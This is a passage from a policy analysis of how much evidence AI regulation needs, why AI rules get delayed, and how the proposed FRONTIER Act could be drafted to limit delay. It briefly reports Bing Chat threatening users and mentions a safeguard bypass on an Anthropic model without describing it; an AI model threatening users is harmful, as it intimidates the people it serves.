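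The same tools could help the groups that, in Wagner's account, drop out because they lack the resources to read a technical record. A small charity could have a model summarize thousands of pages and draft a detailed comment. But the charity still wouldn't have the developers' unpublished test results or take part in the meetings held before an agency proposes a rule.

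## How much evidence to require before regulating AI

Courts make an agency show its evidence before they let a contested rule stand. Legislatures can't be made to do the same, but many people have asked them to hold AI laws to a similar standard. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that California's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had argued against the bill partly because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted lawmakers to leave existing rules alone until they understood AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds beyond that of earlier computer systems.

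Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collected these statements and objected to them in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that a government will have trouble getting any if it insists on too much before acting. The AI newsletter Transformer had already reported that many people calling for evidence-based policy were also critics of SB 1047.

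### Why evidence may be missing

Evidence of AI's dangers can be scarce even when the dangers are real, partly because companies choose what to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes threatened users. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other researchers could not learn from it. Some harms are also hard to measure. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to make hostile statements about a group, but the model may still describe different groups in subtly biased ways.

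A system at risk of a rare disaster can have a clean record until the disaster happens. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this record led engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 10 percent chance of failing on each flight would still complete nine in a row 39 percent of the time.

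Industry also pays for much of the research. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, which found that 88 percent of their AI faculty had at some point worked for or received money from large technology companies. Such ties may influence which questions researchers ask, though they don't make a finding wrong.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with an AI system, from *process* rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules can supply the missing knowledge.

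They list 15 goals for such rules. For example, a government could require developers to:

- register their most capable models, including any they do not release;
- have an independent party assess each model's risks and report its methods and findings;
- document how much computing power they use and where it is;
- document whether they have a procedure for shutting a model down;
- monitor how people use a model after release, and report serious incidents.

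Another goal is to let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors. None of the 15 goals requires first proving which risk is most serious. By the paper's February 2025 count, the European Union fully met nine and the United States government met only one, by having an AI safety institute. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that meet some of the other goals.

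Unless required to, developers might never write the evidence down. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide that warns companies about engineers who email a supervisor about a possible design flaw, because the email could help someone suing the company. If companies heed that warning, investigators who obtain their files will find little evidence of such flaws.

Casper and colleagues answer two objections. Some developers may find the requirements burdensome, but the largest have already promised to do much of what is on the list, such as assessing risks. Others may fear that reports will lead to stricter rules later. The researchers reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy should not need protection from such information.

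But they are too quick to call the downside of registering models "practically negligible". A state may need evidence of danger to defend even a process rule against a developer's First Amendment challenge. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) doesn't distinguish process rules from substantive ones either, so a federal agency that only wants reports from developers must usually go through notice and comment, as it would for a ban.

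### The tobacco and fossil-fuel analogy

Casper and colleagues argue that industries have often demanded more evidence in order to delay regulation. Drawing on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, they describe this pattern in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies backed biased research that cast doubt on the danger, then said it was too early to act.

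Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess the sources of three quotations that sound much alike. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from Lofgren's letter about SB 1047, and the last from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against acting on climate change. The paper also quotes S. J. Green, who headed research at British American Tobacco and later broke with the company: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

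The resemblance shows that people with something to hide can use this argument, but honest people can use it too. Tobacco companies' own research had confirmed the harm. Nobody has shown that AI developers are hiding proof of a catastrophic danger, and AI Frontiers points out that some leading figures in AI draw attention to the risks themselves. Anthropic publishes estimates of the risk its own models pose.

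The paper's cases also favor its conclusion, since the danger turned out to be real in each one. A fair test of whether governments should act early would include false alarms and count what was lost by acting on them.

Ozone depletion is a closer parallel to AI than tobacco is. In a passage the paper quotes, Oreskes and Conway write that scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, which led people to look for it. Serious harm from frontier AI is also largely a prediction, so the ozone example supports requiring developers to look for it, but it does not show how strictly to regulate before they find any.

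### Where the two sides agree

Much of the paper's criticism targets *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), a statement by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers. They wrote that if lawmakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence for the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They also set milestones for the field, such as a list of the ways AI could cause harm and research on the marginal risk of each.

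Casper and colleagues call the milestones too vague for anyone to know when the field has reached them. For example, a detailed catalog of AI risks already existed. Waiting for milestones that nobody can show have been met could postpone regulation indefinitely. They also complain that five of the 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had company ties that the statement did not list. The 17 later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations. Those ties are a reason to read the statement carefully, but they do not refute it.

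Bommasani and many of the same researchers published a fuller version in *Science* in July 2025, with several authors' company ties listed. *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, presents the main message as a call for policy that speeds up the production of evidence. The *Science* article says that people have sometimes used evidence-based policy to justify inaction, citing tobacco and fossil fuels. It asks lawmakers to encourage testing before release, make large developers disclose more about their safety practices to the public, track harms after release, and protect outside researchers from legal threats. Most of these measures are also on Casper and colleagues' list of 15 goals, and their paper thanks Bommasani for discussions.

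Both sides therefore want disclosure rules now and would accept some delay for stricter ones. They also define evidence broadly. The California report, which Bommasani helped write, counts predictions and simulations as well as observed harms.

They still disagree about how to decide which developers a rule covers. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on computing power or cost because governments cannot yet judge models' risks directly. The *Science* article warns against relying entirely on such measures because they can be poor indicators of danger. Under the 2024 statement, supporters of a strict rule must prove their case, while Casper and colleagues worry more about what happens if nobody ever collects the proof.

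SB 1047 would have been hard for either side to classify because it combined a process rule, which required developers to write safety plans, with a substantive one, which banned them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom had to sign or veto the whole bill, so an objection about evidence that applied mainly to the ban also defeated the safety-plan requirement.

A high standard of evidence does more damage if it becomes law. A governor who asks for more evidence can change his mind the next year. If a statute bars an agency from acting until it finds that a model adds significant risk, companies can challenge that finding in court, as they challenged EPA's analysis of asbestos. The atrazine petitioners wanted EPA to adopt a similar condition.

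### Whether AI makes delay costlier

Waiting for evidence is riskier if the danger grows in the meantime. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 are one sign of how fast AI is changing. In this test, a model has to figure out for itself how unfamiliar interactive puzzles work. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and frontier models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, and Mowshowitz reported a score of 79 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

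That took eight months. The median large rule in the Cato Institute's sample took 401 days, about thirteen months. If an agency had begun a rule on the day the test came out, it would finish in the spring of 2027 at that pace, or in the autumn of 2028 at the pace of EPA's air office. These dates don't include time for lawsuits.

The benchmark doesn't measure danger. A model that can solve puzzles may or may not be able to help someone build a weapon, and it may refuse to. Designers of a new test also tend to choose tasks that current models fail, so scores start low and have a lot of room to rise. Scores also depend on the setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with one adapted for OpenAI's models, and a company fighting a rule could argue for whichever figure suited it. Even tests meant to measure safety can mislead. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ren and others, which found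 that many of these tests mostly reflected a model's general capabilities.

The scores do show how quickly a statement about what models cannot do can go out of date. METR relied mainly on such a statement when it judged that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. A regulator who included that judgment in a proposed rule might have to replace it before the final version, and the new evidence would get older during any extra round of comments.

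Fast change also makes early regulation riskier, because a detailed rule written for the models of March might not have suited those of November. This supports the 2024 statement's caution about highly committal policy. It is a weaker objection to requiring developers to report test results, which they would update with each model.

In *Radical Optionality*, an essay published by LawAI in April 2026, Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate well later. They argue that a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will probably have missed its chance, because expert agencies take years to build. They want reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, government testing, and legal definitions that officials can update without a new statute. They expect the costs to fall mainly on taxpayers and the burden on companies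 to be negligible. A negligible burden is plausible for reporting but less so for the mandatory government testing before release that they also suggest, which could delay a product.

The federal government has not spent much on testing AI. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that CAISI, the government's main AI testing body, had an operating budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under President Trump's AI plan.

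### What delayed four AI rules

Governments have already tried to write several binding AI rules, and these offer a more direct test of what causes delay.

| Rule | Start | Proposal | Final | Status in December 2026 | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's automated-decision rules | November 2020, when voters approved a privacy law that called for them | November 2024 | September 2025 | Apply from January 1, 2027 | Long preparation by a new agency |
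| Colorado's AI Act | 2024 legislative session | April 2024 | May 2024 | Never took effect; a narrower law replaces it from January 1, 2027 | Lobbying, mainly over liability |
| US Commerce Department's reporting rule for AI developers | October 2023, with an executive order | September 2024 | None | Abandoned in practice | Change of government |
| EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems | February 2020, with a policy paper | April 2021 | July 2024 | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Missing technical standards |

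American-style explanation duties were not the main cause for any of the four rules. But only the Commerce Department's proposal was subject to the federal APA, and four are too few to support a general conclusion. The table also leaves out rules that agencies never began writing.

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use in hiring or governments use at borders. For most of these systems, the duties were due to start in August 2026. Companies expected to follow technical standards that turn the law's general requirements into specific steps, but the standards were not ready. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member governments, gave the delay final approval on June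 29, about a month before the duties would have applied.

Denmark's standards body, Danish Standards, writes in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* that one reason for the delay was the wish to have standards and guidelines in place first. A law that waits for standards cannot take effect until committees finish writing them. Politics also mattered, as supporters presented the change as a way to reduce burdens and protect Europe's competitiveness. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates and complains that the change was mostly cosmetic and only bought time. Under the new dates, the first high-risk duties will start more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act.

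Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required companies to assess AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending, and to take care to avoid discrimination. It was due to start in February 2026. Governor Jared Polis, who had signed it, wanted changes, and in August 2025 asked legislators to take it up in a special session. According to Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act*, more than 150 lobbyists took part. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that a tentative deal collapsed overnight, mainly over how liable companies should be when their AI discriminates. Robert Rodriguez, the law's main sponsor, said "big tech" opposed the deal because of the liability. Legislators moved the start date to June 30, 2026. Business Law Today denied that the delay was a victory for large technology companies, since the act was still in place.

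In April 2026 xAI sued to block Colorado's law, and the Justice Department joined the suit. A magistrate judge stayed enforcement at the parties' joint request (HR Dive, 2026). Legislators introduced a replacement on May 1, and Governor Polis signed it on May 14 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

Colorado's new law still requires companies to tell people when an automated system played a part in a decision against them. It removed other requirements, including risk management programs, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* by the privacy group EPIC. Colorado therefore gave up several of the process rules that Casper and colleagues want governments to adopt first.

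By January 1, 2027, the attorney general must write rules to clarify the notices, and business groups are now asking for more analysis and more time. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the state had published no quantitative analysis of what the rules would cost companies. The Chamber asked for one, and for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date companies must comply. EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

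Some of the Chamber's complaints have merit. The attorney general promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but that promise would not bind him or his successors, and companies will see the final rules only shortly before they must comply. One draft provision presumes that an automated system influenced a decision whenever a reviewer saw its output and reached the same result. The presumption would apply even when a careful reviewer agreed with the system for independent reasons, though the company could rebut it with evidence. But a cost analysis would be hard to finish by January, so the request for one is also a reason to postpone. The attorney general probably can't grant a general delay, because the legislature wrote the start date into the statute.

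California's rules, which a new privacy agency wrote, let people opt out of some automated decisions or appeal to a human reviewer. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the part of the privacy law they fill in as essentially a placeholder. The final rules came four years and ten months after the vote on the law, and notice and comment took about ten months of that. The agency first had to hire staff and decide what to regulate. It may also have prepared for longer because, as Pierce would argue, agencies expect to have to defend every detail. Companies then got another 15 months to comply.

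In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training and safety tests. The department proposed a rule in September 2024, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Casper and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that the proposal might stall permanently, and the department has never issued a final rule.

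Notice and comment was a secondary cause of the proposal's failure. It left the rule unfinished when the government changed, and a finished rule would have been harder for the new administration to drop. The proposal, a process rule that would have produced evidence, failed for lack of time, not because anyone had proved it unjustified.

The government later needed that kind of information. In the summer of 2026, Amazon reported a way to get around the safeguards on an Anthropic model, and the dispute that followed led to export controls on the company. According to Axios, the government and the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious such a weakness was. One Axios source guessed that a shared standard might have prevented the controls. OpenAI also negotiated with the government before widely releasing its next model. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the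 release, so there was no decision for the company, its competitors or the public to ask it to explain.

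## How to write an AI safety statute that limits delay

The Commerce Department's reporting rule for AI developers was still a proposal when the government changed, so the new administration could leave it unfinished. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill that would put similar duties into a statute, which only Congress could repeal. It would make developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, require outside checks on the largest developers, and let the government order a company to stop using a model. A determined opponent could still delay much of this. The bill's drafters could remove most of the opportunities for delay, but usually with some loss of accountability.

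Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces it to a broader draft called the Great American AI Act. As of early September, *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) listed no action after its referral to two committees, although *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one sponsor wanted a committee vote that month. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will then control both chambers, as *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes, so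 the bill's sponsors may soon be able to reintroduce it with better wording.

### What binds developers without a rule

The bill sorts companies into tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations is a frontier developer. It becomes "large" if it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past 36 months. For "very large" companies, those thresholds rise to $5 billion and $10 billion. Companies in higher tiers must also meet the duties of the lower tiers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, but many of the duties don't depend on them.

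| Duty | Who owes it | When it starts | What Commerce must do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers | At once | Nothing |
| Alert law enforcement within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | At once | Nothing |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | All frontier developers | When Commerce opens a reporting channel, due in 180 days | Open the channel |
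| Summarize the risks of using models internally, normally every three months | Large developers | When Commerce opens a reporting channel, due in 180 days | Open the channel |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | After one year | Nothing |
| Hire an outside auditor each year to check compliance with the framework | Large developers | After one year | Nothing |
| Register with Commerce | Large developers | After one year | Issue a form and set a fee |
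| Hire a licensed organization to assess safety continuously | Very large developers | One year after Commerce issues the first usable license | Issue a rule and license someone |

Even if Commerce did nothing, large developers would have to follow a published framework and pay for an auditor. The auditor could see the unredacted version of everything the company published, access that no state law gives METR. Each day of a violation could bring a separate penalty of up to $1 million, so publishing a framework a year late could cost a developer up to $365 million.

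Writing duties into a statute has a drawback. Congress doesn't have to answer comments or show its evidence, and a mistake stays in force until Congress passes another law, which took 25 years for the asbestos cost test. The drawback is small for a duty to publish a plan and follow it, which should still make sense when models change. It would be large for a list of required tests, a kind of detail the bill leaves to agency rules.

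Some of the duties are weaker than they look. State attorneys general could sue developers, which would matter under an administration that did not want to enforce the law. But they must first opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write, with no deadline. If the Under Secretary never wrote them, a developer could argue that no state had validly opted in. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, says frameworks must meet minimum requirements that Commerce sets by rule. But the bill never requires developers to follow them, and the fines for bad frameworks apply only to violations of another section. Without reducing accountability, the bill could fix each problem with one added sentence, and could also name an existing office to receive incident reports until the new channel opens.

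### Three rules in 180 days

Commerce would have 180 days to issue three sets of rules: the minimum requirements for frameworks, the licensing system for verification organizations, and the criteria for when a change to a model or framework is big enough to trigger new duties. The bill requires notice and comment for each. White House review alone could take all 180 days, with up to 90 for the proposal and 90 for the final rule. If the rules took 401 days, the median for large rules, they would come out about seven months late. The office that has to write them does not exist yet, and the bill funds it only through fees that cover the cost of the registry.

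A tight deadline also helps opponents, who can send long comments and then ask for more time. If Commerce refuses and finishes on time, it will probably have answered some objections badly, and opponents can sue over those. If it grants the extension, it misses the deadline, and the bill sets no consequence for that. EPA missed most of its early deadlines under the Clean Air Act, which expressly lets citizens sue over missed duties. The FRONTIER Act has no such provision. People could still ask a court to compel an overdue rule under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), but they would need standing, which the health groups in the asbestos case failed to show. States that had lost their own AI laws could probably show it more easily.

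Congress has sometimes written statutes so that a default rule takes effect if an agency misses its deadline. In 1984 it gave EPA a schedule for setting treatment standards for hazardous wastes, and banned land disposal of any waste for which EPA missed the final deadline. EPA issued the last set of standards in 1990, the year of that deadline. In 1990 Congress also provided that the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) proposed rules on nutrition labels would become final if the agency finished late. Under either design, companies that delay the agency still face a rule, and it may be worse for them than the one the agency would have written.

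A sensible default for the FRONTIER Act would be for Commerce's proposed framework requirements to bind developers from day 181 until the final rule replaces them. Developers would have to comply before Commerce had answered their comments, and an agency that wanted to avoid answering comments might miss the deadline on purpose. An expiry date would limit this abuse but would reward opponents for delaying the final rule past it. The 180-day limit in the 2017 Regulatory Accountability Act would be too short here. An eighteen-month limit would give Commerce more time than the median large rule takes.

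Interim rules, which take effect before anyone comments, would be even faster. The APA allows them where an agency has good cause, but courts have generally held that a statutory deadline alone is not good cause, so Congress would have to authorize them expressly. In 2022 Congress went further and told Medicare to run the first three rounds of its drug price negotiations through guidance instead of rulemaking. It also barred lawsuits over central choices such as which drugs to include. Medicare published the first prices on schedule two years later, although drug companies had sued on constitutional grounds. But a company had almost no way to contest Medicare's choice of its drug, even if it thought the choice was wrong. A similar bar would be hard to justify for AI, where the evidence is new and a regulator will make technical mistakes.

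Opponents could also challenge a rule because the evidence for it is secret. The bill exempts verification reports from the Freedom of Information Act, and those reports will often contain the best evidence for revising a rule. If Commerce relied on them, a developer could sue because they weren't disclosed, even if it had insisted on keeping them confidential. The statute could let Commerce publish a summary and show the full reports to outside experts who promise to keep them confidential, though the public would have to trust those experts.

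### A verification duty that waits for a license

Very large developers must hire an independent verification organization, which would have access to unredacted records and report on their safety at least every six months. The duty begins one year after Commerce first licenses an organization that has room for a client. If Commerce never issues the licensing rule, or a court cancels it before then, the duty never begins. If Commerce met its deadline, the duty would start about eighteen months after enactment at the earliest, and if the rule took 401 days, more than two years after enactment.

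The bill's safety standard adds to the delay. A verifier must judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and no accepted method exists for weighing the benefits of a general-purpose model against a rare disaster. Before licensing a verifier, Commerce must find that "every element" of the verifier's plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses meet this standard. A developer that wanted to avoid verification could challenge the first license and demand a justification for each element, much as companies used the cost test against the asbestos ban. Commerce must also revoke a verifier's license if models it verified turn out to fall short, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it. That could discourage organizations from applying.

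The standard provides little protection in return. The bill doesn't prohibit a developer from releasing a model that fails the standard. The developer must describe what it will do about the verifier's recommendations, and the fines apply to companies that fail to report or cooperate. Commerce could make corrections mandatory by rule, but that rule would also need notice and comment.

Congress could require officials to find only that a license applicant is independent and competent, though they might then license organizations with poor methods. It could also separate risk from benefit, as its 2016 reform of the chemicals law separated risk from cost. A verifier might then report that a very useful model was too risky without considering what people would lose if they couldn't use it, but officials would have to consider that loss before acting.

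The statute needs a default in case Commerce is slow to license reviewers. If Commerce has licensed nobody after eighteen months, the statute could require very large developers to hire an unlicensed organization that meets set criteria. The bill already has criteria for the annual compliance auditors, who must be competent, have no financial interest in the developer, and receive payment that does not depend on the result. But developers would probably choose reviewers they expected to be lenient, and some reviewers might refuse the work because the bill protects only licensed organizations from lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe.

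### Thresholds that only rise

The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but may not lower them. Every two years Commerce must decide whether an increase is warranted and publish its reasons. Developers can use that review to press for an increase, and perhaps sue if Commerce refuses. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If a dangerous model could be trained with half the computing power of today's threshold, Commerce would have to wait for Congress to lower the threshold.

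The sponsors wanted to spare smaller companies. In a statement that Rep. Jay Obernolte published with the bill, Representative Scott Franklin said it covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". The European Union's AI Act is more flexible, since the European Commission can change the law's computing threshold as technology improves and can designate individual models below it. Congress could let the Commerce Department lower the threshold by rule, but not below a floor set in the statute. Small companies would lose some certainty, but they would know how low the threshold could go.

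Regulating companies by revenue or spending, rather than regulating individual models, avoids some delay because an agency can apply these thresholds using a company's accounts, without proving that any one model is dangerous. The thresholds also cover models a company never releases. The bill's upper tiers work this way only partly, because they apply only to frontier developers. A company that spent $10 billion on AI but kept every model just under 10^26 operations would have no obligations under the bill.

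Congress could drop the computing test for the upper tiers. Some companies would then have to write frameworks for models that pose no serious danger, and the burden would depend on a company's size instead of its conduct. A small company that built a dangerous model cheaply would still escape these requirements, so a model-based test is worth keeping for the lowest tier.

### Orders to stop a model

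The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model without writing any rule. The Secretary would have to find in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does. In an emergency the Secretary could first issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The timetable would be:

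- The order takes effect when the company receives it.
- The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing.
- The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. The government has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
- The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
- A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding.

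The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force, and must first decide any hearing the company requests. If a company requests a hearing on day 10, the decision is due by day 40, which leaves five days for the final order. If the decision comes on day 46, the provisional order has lapsed and the Secretary can no longer issue a final one. The bill also forbids a second provisional order unless it rests on materially different facts. A company therefore has a strong reason to fill the hearing with technical material, because it needs to delay the decision by only a few days.

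Missing that deadline would be serious because the bill allows no other federal route. Neither an agency nor the President could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through these orders, and a developer could sue over any attempt to do so another way. This helps accountability. If the law had applied to the export controls on Anthropic in the summer of 2026, the company could have argued that the government was really acting against a catastrophic risk and owed it written reasons and a hearing. But the only route should not close because a decision is one day late. Congress could keep a provisional order in force until the hearing decision, up to a maximum of perhaps 75 days, or let the Justice Department ask a judge to extend it. Asking a judge is better because a longer automatic order would keep a product off the market for another month on a preliminary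 determination.

The bill gives companies too little protection against provisional orders. Courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, so they may never review an order that the Secretary lets lapse. The Secretary must publish final orders but not provisional ones, although Congress gets a copy within three days. An official could block a company's product launch for six weeks as a favor to a competitor, and no judge would examine the evidence. The bill preserves claims that the law is unconstitutional. That exception may not cover a claim that one order punished a company for what its model said, though courts are reluctant to read a statute as shutting out constitutional claims. Publishing provisional orders, with secrets removed, and letting a judge review them afterwards would not slow the government.

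The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which could also lead to a dispute over when the power applies. The Secretary could argue that a model with a foreseeable risk of mass harm presents that risk today. The developer would reply that "imminent" means about to happen. Since *Loper Bright*, judges would decide the question without deferring to the Secretary. Congress could settle it in advance by covering harm that might occur before the government could finish an ordinary proceeding. That standard is narrower than the Secretary's reading and broader than the developer's.

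Even a Secretary with clear authority might lack evidence, because the bill contains no general power to inspect a developer or demand its documents. Verification organizations must tell the Secretary within 72 hours about an imminent catastrophic risk, but this requirement covers only very large developers and has no effect until Commerce has licensed a verification organization. A delay in the licensing rule would therefore weaken the emergency power too. Congress could give the Secretary subpoena power, with the trade secret protection that the bill already provides elsewhere.

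### Making developers prove safety first

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can release a model unless the government acts, but a drug company cannot sell a new drug until it has supplied evidence that the drug is safe and effective and FDA has approved it. Delay therefore hurts the drug company. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund FDA's reviewers in return for targets on review times, which suggests how much they value speed. FDA also does not need notice and comment for each approval, because an approval is a decision about one product.

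Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. The bill would require the most powerful developers to submit models to the Energy Department for testing before putting them on the market.

An approval system would suit AI less well than it suits drugs. Clinical trials have settled methods, while tests of dangerous AI abilities can be out of date within months. Agencies miss deadlines even when companies press them, as EPA does with new chemicals. An approval system would also make officials much less accountable. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official who wanted to punish a company for its model's political answers would have to sign an order and give reasons, at least to the company and Congress, but under an approval system the official could leave the company's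 application unanswered.

A time limit would help, but Congress would have to choose what happens if the agency misses it. Refusal by default would hold up useful models, while approval by default would again let the developer benefit from delay. From 1938 to 1962, a new drug application took effect automatically if FDA did not object in time, so an overworked agency let drugs through.

A narrower shift of the burden of proof seems easier to defend. Under the FRONTIER Act, keeping a dangerous model out of use for a year would take a final order and three renewals, each requiring a finding that the developer could challenge. Congress could instead let the first final order stand until the developer showed it had fixed the problem. The Act already requires the order to describe any corrective action that could remove the risk, so the developer would know what to prove. If no fix existed, the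 developer could not get the order lifted this way, so a judge should be able to reconsider such orders at regular intervals.

### What a court may do with a flawed rule

The bill sends lawsuits over emergency orders to the federal district court in Washington and directs judges to expedite them, but it does neither for lawsuits over rules. Opponents of a rule could choose among courts, and under *Corner Post* a company founded in 2030 could challenge a rule from 2027. The Clean Air Act generally gives challengers 60 days and sends disputes over national rules to the D.C. Circuit. Copying both provisions would do little harm, because existing companies could still sue and later ones could petition Commerce to change the rule.

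Vacatur is the larger danger. Congress could require remand without vacatur when a court faults the explanation or a late disclosure, and reserve vacatur for rules that exceed the statute. The history of the airline fee rule suggests that the law should also bar courts from suspending a rule while the agency fixes it, which the Fifth Circuit did in that case, and set a deadline for the fix. It should also prevent an agency from agreeing to vacatur, so that a new administration has to repeal the rule openly. The drawbacks are that companies would have to obey a rule that a court had found unlawful, and Commerce would have less reason to get the rule right the first time. Courts should still be able to suspend a requirement to publish a trade secret, since publication can't be undone.

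The Clean Air Act offers a milder alternative, under which a court may invalidate a rule for a procedural error only if the rule would probably have changed significantly without the error. This keeps minor mistakes from defeating a rule, but judges may not apply the provision as Congress hoped. Justice Barrett relied on it in her dissent in *Ohio v. EPA*, and the majority suspended EPA's rule anyway.

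Shapiro and Murphy propose changing hard look review to let an agency defend a rule with reasons it develops after issuing it, which *Chenery* forbids. Opponents would gain less from hunting for unanswered comments, because the agency could answer them later. An AI regulator could also rely on tests run after it issued the rule. The main objection, which the D.C. Circuit raised in the actuaries case, is that agencies would have no practical reason to explain rules on time. People who disagreed with the new reasons would also have no chance to comment on them. The change would make it easier to repeal protections too, since officials could cancel a safety rule first and find a justification later.

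Congress could adopt a limited version for AI rules. After a lawsuit began, the Under Secretary, not the government's lawyers, could publish one supplementary explanation and take brief comments on it. Commerce could then repair the small omissions that opponents exploit. An explanation added two months later probably wouldn't save a rule that had no good reason behind it.

### State laws and the incentive to finish

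The bill bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's summary lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The word "new" may let California argue that SB 53, which is already in force, survives, so the clause would probably lead to a lawsuit.

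An earlier draft limited preemption to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act sets no start or end date for preemption, so states would lose their powers on enactment. The federal framework duty would begin a year later, and the verification duty might never begin. During that first year, if the preemption clause covers SB 53, neither California nor Commerce could make developers publish and follow a framework. The bill also does not restore state laws if a court strikes down the federal disclosure duties under the First Amendment. A developer that wanted less oversight would therefore benefit from delaying the federal duties or getting them struck down.

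Congress could reverse that incentive by preempting state law in each area only once the matching federal duty takes effect, and ending the preemption if a court strikes the duty down. Developers that wanted a single national standard would then have a reason to help Commerce finish the licensing rule. They would have to follow both state and federal requirements for a while, though the three state laws are similar enough that one framework could probably satisfy all of them.

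## How to write a regulator's AI risk assessment that can be defended and updated

Even under a well-drafted AI statute, officials would have to write down how dangerous a model is. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the Secretary of Commerce could not stop a model without a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Opponents of a rule or order usually attack these documents first, and agencies have often made them easy to attack. In the asbestos case, EPA disclosed important estimates too late for anyone to check them. In an earlier benzene case, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) did not estimate the risk at all.

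### The benzene decision

Benzene, an ingredient of gasoline, causes leukemia at high exposures. From 1971 OSHA let employers expose workers to air containing up to 10 parts per million (ppm) of benzene. In 1978 it cut the limit to 1 ppm, although nearly all its evidence concerned levels well above 10. Under its general policy for chemicals that cause cancer, OSHA assumed that no level was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and set the limit as low as industry could manage. When it proposed the rule, it asked the public whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit, but not whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

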